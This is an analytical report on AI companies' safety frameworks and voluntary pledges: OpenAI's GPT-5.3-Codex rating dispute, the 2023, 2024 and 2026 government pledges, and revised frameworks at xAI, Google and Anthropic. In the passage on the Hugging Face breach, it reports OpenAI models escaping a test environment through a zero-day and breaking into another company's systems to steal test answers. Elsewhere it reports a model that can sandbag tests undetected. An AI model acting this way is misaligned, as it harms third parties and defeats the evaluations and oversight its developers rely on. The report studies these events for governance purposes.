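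OpenAI based this rating on three tests of hacking ability, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, scoring 87% on the benchmark OpenAI uses to measure it, compared with 90% for the new model. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. The improvement was much clearer in a simulated computer network, where the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor completed 8.

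The model might not have been rated High if the promise had depended on tests by the security company Irregular. Irregular tested a near-final version, which did not complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes that version as "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI deserves some credit for the rating, because it chose the more cautious option when it was unsure. The dispute was about which safeguards the rating required. Under the framework, those safeguards include protection against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills might break out of the systems that confine it, so this protection matters even if no outsider uses the model.

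OpenAI said these safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy. It defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. The company wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

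The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken its own rules. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion.

### The two readings, line by line

Four passages in the framework matter most. The table sets out how each fits the two readings.

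| Passage | OpenAI's reading: High and autonomous | Critics' reading: High is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the risk: "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that escapes its controls could undermine OpenAI's other protections | Autonomy is part of the danger, so the safeguards are unnecessary without it | The phrase explains one risk and does not limit the list of safeguards beside it |
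| List of safeguards: protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The reader should carry the autonomy condition over from the description of the risk | The only further condition is large-scale internal use |
| Entry on long-range autonomy: a model with "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories" requires a misalignment report | The entry concerns models that have long-range autonomy, and its heading is "Potential response" | A High rating by itself requires a report |
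| Appendix on misalignment: "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one way to show that the risk is low enough | If autonomy were already a condition, OpenAI would rarely need this option | OpenAI has to show that the model lacks autonomy |

The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with", appears in the framework's column describing risks, but the column listing what OpenAI must do doesn't mention autonomy. The entry on long-range autonomy could support either side.

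The strongest evidence for the critics' reading is in the appendix, which lets OpenAI satisfy the misalignment requirement by using tests to show that a model can't act autonomously. If the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never use this option for them, because it would already have found that they can act autonomously. The option makes sense on the critics' reading, in which a High rating creates the duty and evidence that the model lacks autonomy is one way to meet it. At the High level, the framework's table requires misalignment safeguards only for cybersecurity.

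Both readings would let OpenAI release a model that clearly lacked autonomy. They differ when nobody knows whether a model has it. On the critics' reading, OpenAI must then produce evidence that the model lacks autonomy or use another safeguard, while on OpenAI's reading it has no duty until somebody finds that the model has autonomy.

OpenAI did not know for certain whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the results (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026). The Midas Project replied that even OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

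Other evidence was mixed. Irregular found that the model still struggled to plan over many steps and to adapt when its assumptions were wrong. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the results from its simulated network suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

OpenAI treated its doubts about the two conditions in opposite ways. It treated the hacking condition as met because it could not rule out that the model had High ability. It also had no reliable way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it treated that condition as unmet because it had no evidence that the model was capable of it. Because the promise requires both conditions, the less cautious approach to autonomy was enough to keep it from taking effect.

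As a partial safeguard, OpenAI had been monitoring how its staff used internal Codex models for five months, and the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency towards misalignment. But the system reviewed activity only afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be adequate for the framework's safeguards report. OpenAI therefore needed its narrower reading to justify proceeding.

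The critics' reading fits the text better, though OpenAI may be telling the truth about what its drafters intended. OpenAI's case is also weaker because it published its clarification on the day of the release, in the document that was supposed to show it had followed the framework. As the Midas Project argued, OpenAI could have clarified the rule before the release.

Nolan also reported that the group had accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

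### The Hugging Face breach and the "Critical" level

In July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of an internal test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown security flaw (a zero-day). They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that a model behind such an attack "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were.

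The breach involved newer models, so it does not settle the February dispute. But it shows the disadvantage of waiting for evidence of autonomy before adding safeguards, since that evidence may come from an accident. OpenAI wrote in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every test and training run in which models could use tools.

Critics now argued that the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. A model qualifies if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

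Johnston thought that a plain reading supported the critics, but noted that "all severity levels" left room for dispute. The models might not have used flaws of the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. That objection doesn't apply to the second definition, which has no wording about severity. To argue that the second definition wasn't met, OpenAI would have to claim, for example, that the attack strategy was not new or that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target.

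OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical. (Astra had no part in the breach.)

Under the framework, OpenAI would "halt further development" in response to a Critical model, but only until it has "specified" sufficient safeguards and security standards. Taken alone, this wording would allow OpenAI to resume development once it had described the safeguards in writing, even if it had not built them. However, the framework separately requires sufficient safeguards during development.

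On August 7, OpenAI stopped internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some other training and testing of Astra continued because it met the new requirements.

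Whether this satisfied the promise depends on when OpenAI had specified good enough standards, and on whether "cannot rule out" counted as reaching the Critical level. OpenAI's posts don't make either point clear. Still, the episode is evidence that a conditional promise can affect what a company does. OpenAI applied the cautious test again, accepted delays and added monitoring that it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. These measures were also a response to the Hugging Face breach, not only to the framework.

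OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On August 18, it still said it would make the update. On September 1, it concluded that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stronger protections for Astra, including an alignment test that the model must pass before staff can use it. The company also found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when researchers told it to. A threshold based on test results will be harder to rely on if future models do this without being told.

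### Conditions that depend on competitors

A company can also make its safeguards depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then adjust its safeguards only if:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
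- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are joined by "and", but here that strengthens the promise. They limit an exception, so each one reduces the cases in which OpenAI can relax its safeguards.

Another passage in the framework has no such conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments" by other companies. A careless release by a competitor could therefore make weaker safeguards seem sufficient without any public acknowledgement. OpenAI probably meant the stricter clause to govern such cases, but the framework doesn't make this clear.

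The choice of baseline can also affect whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps later models out of the baseline. If the baseline were today's tools, an OpenAI model might seem to add little because a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one.

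Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let standards weaken collectively. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100. Company A is at 80 and company B at 70 when company C releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 40. If A and B each have a clause requiring them only to stay above C, both could drop to 41. If C later drops to 20, they could drop to 21. The least careful company would set the standard for everyone, while A and B could still claim to be safer than C.

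OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met the condition. Several companies could each decide that their own small reduction makes no meaningful difference, even if the reductions together do.

The opposing argument is that one company's restraint may achieve little. Just after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. A company that pauses alone may also lose customers to less careful competitors and lose some of its influence over how the technology develops.

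How much one company's pause reduces risk depends on whether would-be attackers switch to another company's model. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help with a severe cyberattack, and each model independently has a 5% chance of enabling one in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If one company withdraws its model and the people who would have misused it give up, the chance falls to about 19%. If they all switch to another company's model, it stays at about 23%.

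This argument is much weaker when the danger comes from a company's own model. If OpenAI had not been running the two models that breached Hugging Face, they could not have carried out the attack, and no competitor's model would have replaced them in that test. A company could therefore reasonably adjust its safeguards against misuse in response to competitors' behaviour while keeping its protections against misalignment fixed. OpenAI's clause does not separate the two, and allows the company to adjust whatever safeguards it requires "in that capability area", which for cybersecurity include those meant to keep its own models under control.

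## What do joint pledges to governments bind companies to?

Joint pledges to governments could in principle give a company less reason to lower its safeguards to a competitor's level, because the competitor would have promised to keep the same ones. AI companies have signed three major joint pledges: with the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and with the White House again on September 29, 2026. All three are voluntary, and none sets a penalty for breaking it.

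| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | 7 in July, 8 more in September, Apple in July 2024 | 16 | 6 |
| Duties | Eight, including attacking models to find flaws, protecting weights, marking AI-made audio and images, and publishing reports | Eight, including setting risk thresholds and publishing a safety framework | Four: internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside assessment, a board committee |
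| Systems in scope | For most duties about models, only those more powerful than a baseline | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | "Frontier models" |
| Undefined terms | "Overall more powerful", "major", "significant" | "Severe", "intolerable" | "Frontier", "robust", "independent", "as intended" |
| Deadlines | None | A framework by the next summit, in February 2025 | None in the text; the companies set some in December |
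| Consequence of a breach | None stated | None stated | None stated; President Trump called it "morally binding" |

### Which models the 2023 pledge covers

Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the scope of the 2023 pledge changed within two months. The July version covered models more powerful than the industry's frontier, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and, for image generation, DALL-E 2. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the baseline from the industry's frontier to each company's own best model.

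The wording probably changed because of the new signatories, which included IBM and Salesforce. Few of their models were likely to outperform GPT-4, so the July wording would have committed them to little.

For example, suppose a single scale could measure a model's overall power. Company A's best public model scores 90 and company B's scores 60.

| New public model | July wording | September wording |
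| --- | --- | --- |
| A releases a model that scores 95 | Covered | Covered |
| A releases a cheaper model that scores 85 | Not covered | Not covered |
| B releases a model that scores 70 | Not covered | Covered |
| A releases a model that scores 95 but has an unreleased one at 100 | Covered | Not covered |

Neither version covers A's cheaper model, although that model is more powerful than anything B sells. The last row follows from the wording of the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which sets the baseline as the most advanced model "produced by" the company. That can include a model the company has never released. On a literal reading, a company that keeps its strongest model in-house could release its second strongest without the pledge covering it.

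Other qualifiers also narrow the duties. Companies promised to develop a red-teaming programme, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, for "major" public releases in scope, and to produce reports on "significant" ones. The reports should include safety tests, but a company can leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it considers irresponsible to publish.

It is also unclear whether the pledge is still in force. The companies "intend" it to last until regulations cover "substantially the same issues". California's SB 53 now requires some of the same reporting but not watermarks, so a company could argue that the pledge has lapsed, though a critic could dispute this.

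### The exclusions from the watermarking promise

The 2023 promise to mark AI-generated content, through watermarks or provenance data (a record of where a file came from), left out writing, as Ee and O'Brien noted. The September text has four more limits. A company has to mark an image or a recording only if:

- the system that made it is publicly available;
- the system is within the pledge's scope;
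- the company introduced the system after developing its watermark;
- people could mistake the content for reality, and the company did not design it to be recognisable as AI-made.

The last limit is sensible, since people don't mistake a cartoon for reality and most know that an AI assistant's default voice is artificial. The limit on timing is harder to defend because the pledge sets no deadline for developing a watermark. A company that takes three years to develop one never has to mark the output of any system it launched in the meantime.

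The September text may also exclude image generators. The July text compared them with DALL-E 2, but the September text has no separate baseline for them, so an image generator would have to be "overall more powerful" than the company's best model of any kind. A specialised tool is unlikely to be more powerful overall than a flagship chatbot. The White House is very unlikely to have intended this, because it would exclude most of the systems the promise is about.

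### What the companies could show for it

Wang and colleagues checked how much evidence of compliance the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight duties into 30 indicators based on the pledge's wording, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff access model weights. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise.

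Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest. The researchers name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement, along with differences in how much detail companies publish.

The average score was 53.3% and the median was 50%.

| Score | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| 83.3% | OpenAI |
| 80.0% | Anthropic |
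| 76.7% | Google |
| 73.3% | Microsoft |
| 66.7% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53.3% | IBM |
| 50.0% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43.3% | Cohere |
| 36.7% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13.3% | Apple |

(The published paper prints 36.7% for Adobe, but only 50% fits the averages it reports.)

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The researchers doubt that the extra two months explain this, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They think the pledge suited the first group's business better. Some duties, such as protecting model weights, made little sense for later signatories that mostly don't develop models.

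Scores also varied widely between duties. Watermarking had the highest average, 92.2%, but many companies got full scores because they made no audio or image models. Among the eight that did, the average was about 84%. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws averaged 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Sharing information averaged about 53%. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

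The lowest average score was for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual company scores fit 17%.

These percentages do not measure how much of the pledge each company kept. Only one of the eight duties required companies to publish anything, so a company could fulfil all the others and still score badly. This matters most for model weights, because describing their defences in detail may help someone steal them. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure is possible.

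The method was lenient in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The 30 indicators count equally, so public reporting, which has seven, affects the total far more than rewards for finding flaws, which have two. All 16 companies passed one of the seven, which was whether they describe what their models can do. They probably would have done this without a pledge, since such descriptions help sell the product.

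The study cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did, because there is no record of what they would have done without it. To make later pledges easier to check, Wang and colleagues recommend specifying what evidence would be enough to show that each duty was met, fitting duties to each company's role, and requiring public progress reports.

### The Seoul commitments

Signatories to the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could check whether a company had published one, but not whether it was any good. The signatories also came from more countries, and included Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China.

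Each framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep a model's risk below its threshold would not develop or deploy the model. Neither White House pledge contains a promise this strong.

How much the promise requires depends on the threshold, though, and each company sets its own. Suppose two companies sign the same text, but one treats a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe as intolerable and the other sets its threshold at 10%. If each has a model with a 5% chance, only the first company has to stop.

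### Testing before release under the June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. Unlike with the three pledges, the government drew up the terms and companies decide whether to take part. The government already had agreements with some developers to evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

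According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring a model's hacking ability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term unrelated to Anthropic's covered models. The agencies would then design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

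Companies that take part give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before a wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that certain operators of critical infrastructure can also get early access. "Up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a company that gave the government three days might still be taking part. The executive order also creates no licensing or clearance requirement, so a bad result does not by itself stop a release.

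The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon would not reach it.

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In a September 9 letter, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

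Outsiders therefore can't check whether a model crossed the threshold, how long the government had it or what the tests found. They may learn that a test took place if the company or the government announces it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that secrecy also gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could use published questions to train a model to do well or badly on the test, and the questions might reveal what the NSA knows about weaknesses in important systems. These reasons apply much less to the list of participating companies or the length of the access period. Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the framework while the government largely left out open-source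 developers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

The arrangement may also be less voluntary than it looks. In June, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen security. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this an implicit threat to every developer. It argues that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind when it agreed to a government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This is a plausible inference about OpenAI's motives. If it is right, a company that refuses to cooperate risks losing the ability to sell its best model, a much more serious consequence than any set out in the three joint pledges.

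### The 2026 Accord, layer by layer

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long, including a page of signatures. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits".

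The Accord's first layer is "robust internal controls" to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as their developers intend, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the wording. Companies must monitor models during training as well as deployment, so the Accord covers models that are never released, unlike the 2023 promises about public releases. But it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop.

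The controls must also "ensure" that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the most demanding duty in the Accord, because it commits companies to a result. If one of OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers again, as two did in July, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had kept this commitment. The word "unintended" leaves some room for dispute over whose intentions count. If a customer asks an AI agent to fetch a file from a supplier's server and the agent guesses the password, the customer intended the agent to get the file, but the developer may not have intended it to guess passwords, and the supplier did not intend either.

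Under the second layer, each company must "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. The Accord doesn't list the team's powers, so a team that could report a problem but not delay a launch might qualify. Reporting a problem may not get it fixed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach.

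The third layer is outside assessment. The fourth is an independent board committee, which oversees the work, receives reports from internal teams and outside assessors, and ensures that the company fixes problems. Independent directors usually have no job at the company or close financial ties to it. At Meta, however, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who objected to a launch.

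The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, but commit to the four layers whether or not a law requires them.

### Who audits, what they examine and who sees the results

The Accord requires an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't define "independent" or set any qualifications for the role. Each company chooses its own assessor and can presumably replace one whose findings it dislikes.

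"Auditor or evaluator" also covers two kinds of work. An auditor typically compares a company's procedures with a written standard, while an evaluator such as Irregular or METR tests the model. Because of the "or", a company could meet the pledge by hiring a firm to check its procedures, without ever having an outsider test the model.

Whichever assessor the company hires checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company's monitoring system reviews 1% of the actions its AI agents take. An auditor who confirms that the system reviews 1% can report that the control works, and the Accord does not require the auditor to judge whether 1% is enough.

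The results go to the board committee. The Accord does not commit companies to publishing them or sending them to the government, although one of its stated aims is to give customers and the public confidence. The 2023 pledge went further on this point, requiring public reports on significant new models.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from commercial auditors. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, sees a giant loophole in the lack of rules on who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells the accredited AI assurance that the article discusses, as a note above the article discloses. Another commercial auditor argues that a credible market protects the public and stops careless firms from undercutting careful ones (*I audit tech companies for a living*, Federal News Network, 2026).

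Both firms would gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors, but they are right that the Accord would accept almost any assessor. Accreditation would solve only part of the problem, because even a fully qualified auditor would check only whether the controls work as the company intends.

Supporters mostly defend the Accord as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord positive in many ways but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. The six companies also reached an agreement far faster than a law would have passed, when Congress was deadlocked and Trump opposed federal legislation.

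Critics object that the companies are still supervising themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. The two sides disagree largely about incentives. Supporters expect companies to police themselves because an accident would hurt them too, while Pascal argues that the public bears much of the harm from unsafe decisions. Trump's own remarks gave the critics some support. On the day he signed a text that requires outsiders to assess how companies control their models, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models".

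### The dates announced in December

The Accord set no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
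| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check. Anyone can see whether a company has announced a roadmap by December 31, and journalists can ask each of the six for the name of its auditor.

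Four of the five items are firm, but a company only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting. Each company writes its own minimum standards but must hire its auditor a month before they have to be in place, so an auditor hired in December may have little to audit against until February.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, schedule the first assessment for late 2027 and still meet the hiring deadline. By then, if it keeps releasing models at the 2026 pace, it will have replaced the ones it was selling when it signed.

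## Why has the wording of safety frameworks loosened, and when is that reasonable?

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments wrote their own safety frameworks and kept the power to change them. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Defenders argue that nobody can write good rules for abilities that don't exist yet. Critics reply that the companies backed away from their promises as soon as keeping them looked expensive.

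### How firm the wording was in 2025

Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, give the most detailed picture of the frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria each and published their reasoning for all 780 scores. One criterion is whether the company defines the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, 50% if it describes the practice with important gaps, and 100% if it couldn't do better.

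The criteria have different weights and fall into four groups that count equally. Anthropic's total is therefore (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4, or about 34%.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
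| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
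| Best of each | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

(SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, to write its framework.)

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copies the best wording any company has used for each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. This weakens the argument that firmer wording is impractical, especially for governance, where the gap is widest. But it doesn't refute that argument, because a promise that suits one company may not suit another, and no company has tried to keep all of these promises at once.

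Frameworks received less credit for phrases such as "we may consider" and "as appropriate" than for "we will". The researchers reason that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before the danger arrives, and discretionary language leaves them little to examine. Google's greater reliance on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary" helps explain why it scored slightly below Meta, although other rankings put Google ahead. Some criteria also gave credit for outside audits, since an auditor who sees what a company does can hold it to account even if its public wording is loose.

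A low score does not prove that a company is careless. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company with strong internal practices and a short document could score worse than one with weak practices and a long document. For example, the researchers gave Anthropic no credit for a testing practice described in a 2022 research paper because they could not tell whether it was a lasting policy or an abandoned experiment. A high score doesn't prove good practice either. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can also earn points for a threshold that is too high to catch anything.

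The scores show how much a company has committed to in writing, which changes when it revises the text. The researchers found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They warn that unless a company publishes a list of changes with its reasons, outsiders will struggle to tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

### Revisions at xAI and Google

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller version in August. Gallagher describes the draft as mostly placeholders, but it did contain specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. In July, between the two, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

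Google has both tightened and loosened its safety framework. Version 3.0, from September 2025, extended version 2.0 to cover harmful manipulation and some internal uses of models. Version 3.1, from April 2026, made it easier for Google to skip assessing an updated model.

| Revision | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Specific capability thresholds, in a draft | Those thresholds gone; a new limit of 50% on lying |
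| Google, version 2.0 to 3.0 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | A threshold for harmful manipulation |
| Google, version 3.0 to 3.1 | New assessment after "a material increase in performance" | New assessment only if Google also believes the increase could undermine its case for accepting the risk |

xAI removed the thresholds in its first draft just after a model had crossed them. The draft was not yet a commitment, and xAI may have decided that those thresholds measured the wrong things. But a week after publishing its limit on lying, it released a model that exceeded that limit too.

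Neither xAI nor Google seems to have fixed the weak points by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and advised Google to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". It collected evidence up to June 3, about two months after Google published version 3.1.

### Anthropic's earlier, smaller changes

Anthropic publishes a fuller record of its changes, so outsiders can judge each one separately. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes back to the first version, from September 2023.

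In October 2024, Anthropic extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late. Another old rule required a safety buffer so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because its methods could not make such precise predictions. Little was lost when Anthropic replaced that rule with a looser one, since it could not follow the original.

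Anthropic's May 2025 change to its "ASL-3" security standard, a set of protections against theft of its model weights, is harder to judge. The company widened the group of insiders the standard did not have to stop from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that someone who wanted help with a weapon would more likely trick the public model than steal the weights. That is plausible, but Anthropic put the standard into effect the same month, so it weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

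### The end of the promise to pause alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it on February 24, 2026. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.4, which kept the structure of version 3.0.

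| Matter | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic does not train or deploy it | Anthropic explains publicly whether the benefits justify the risk |
| Strict safeguards for future models | Required of Anthropic | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Anthropic's own safety plans | Safeguards tied to thresholds | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
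| Delay | Whenever the required safeguards are missing | Promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |

The two situations concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor close to one has good safeguards and Anthropic's own are worse. It does not promise to delay if even one close competitor lacks good safeguards. Yet Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and considers it likely enough to prepare for.

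### Karnofsky's and Kaplan's reasons

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He writes that their main purpose was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy and build agreement about the risks. He adds that having a company pause alone was never a major part of the plan.

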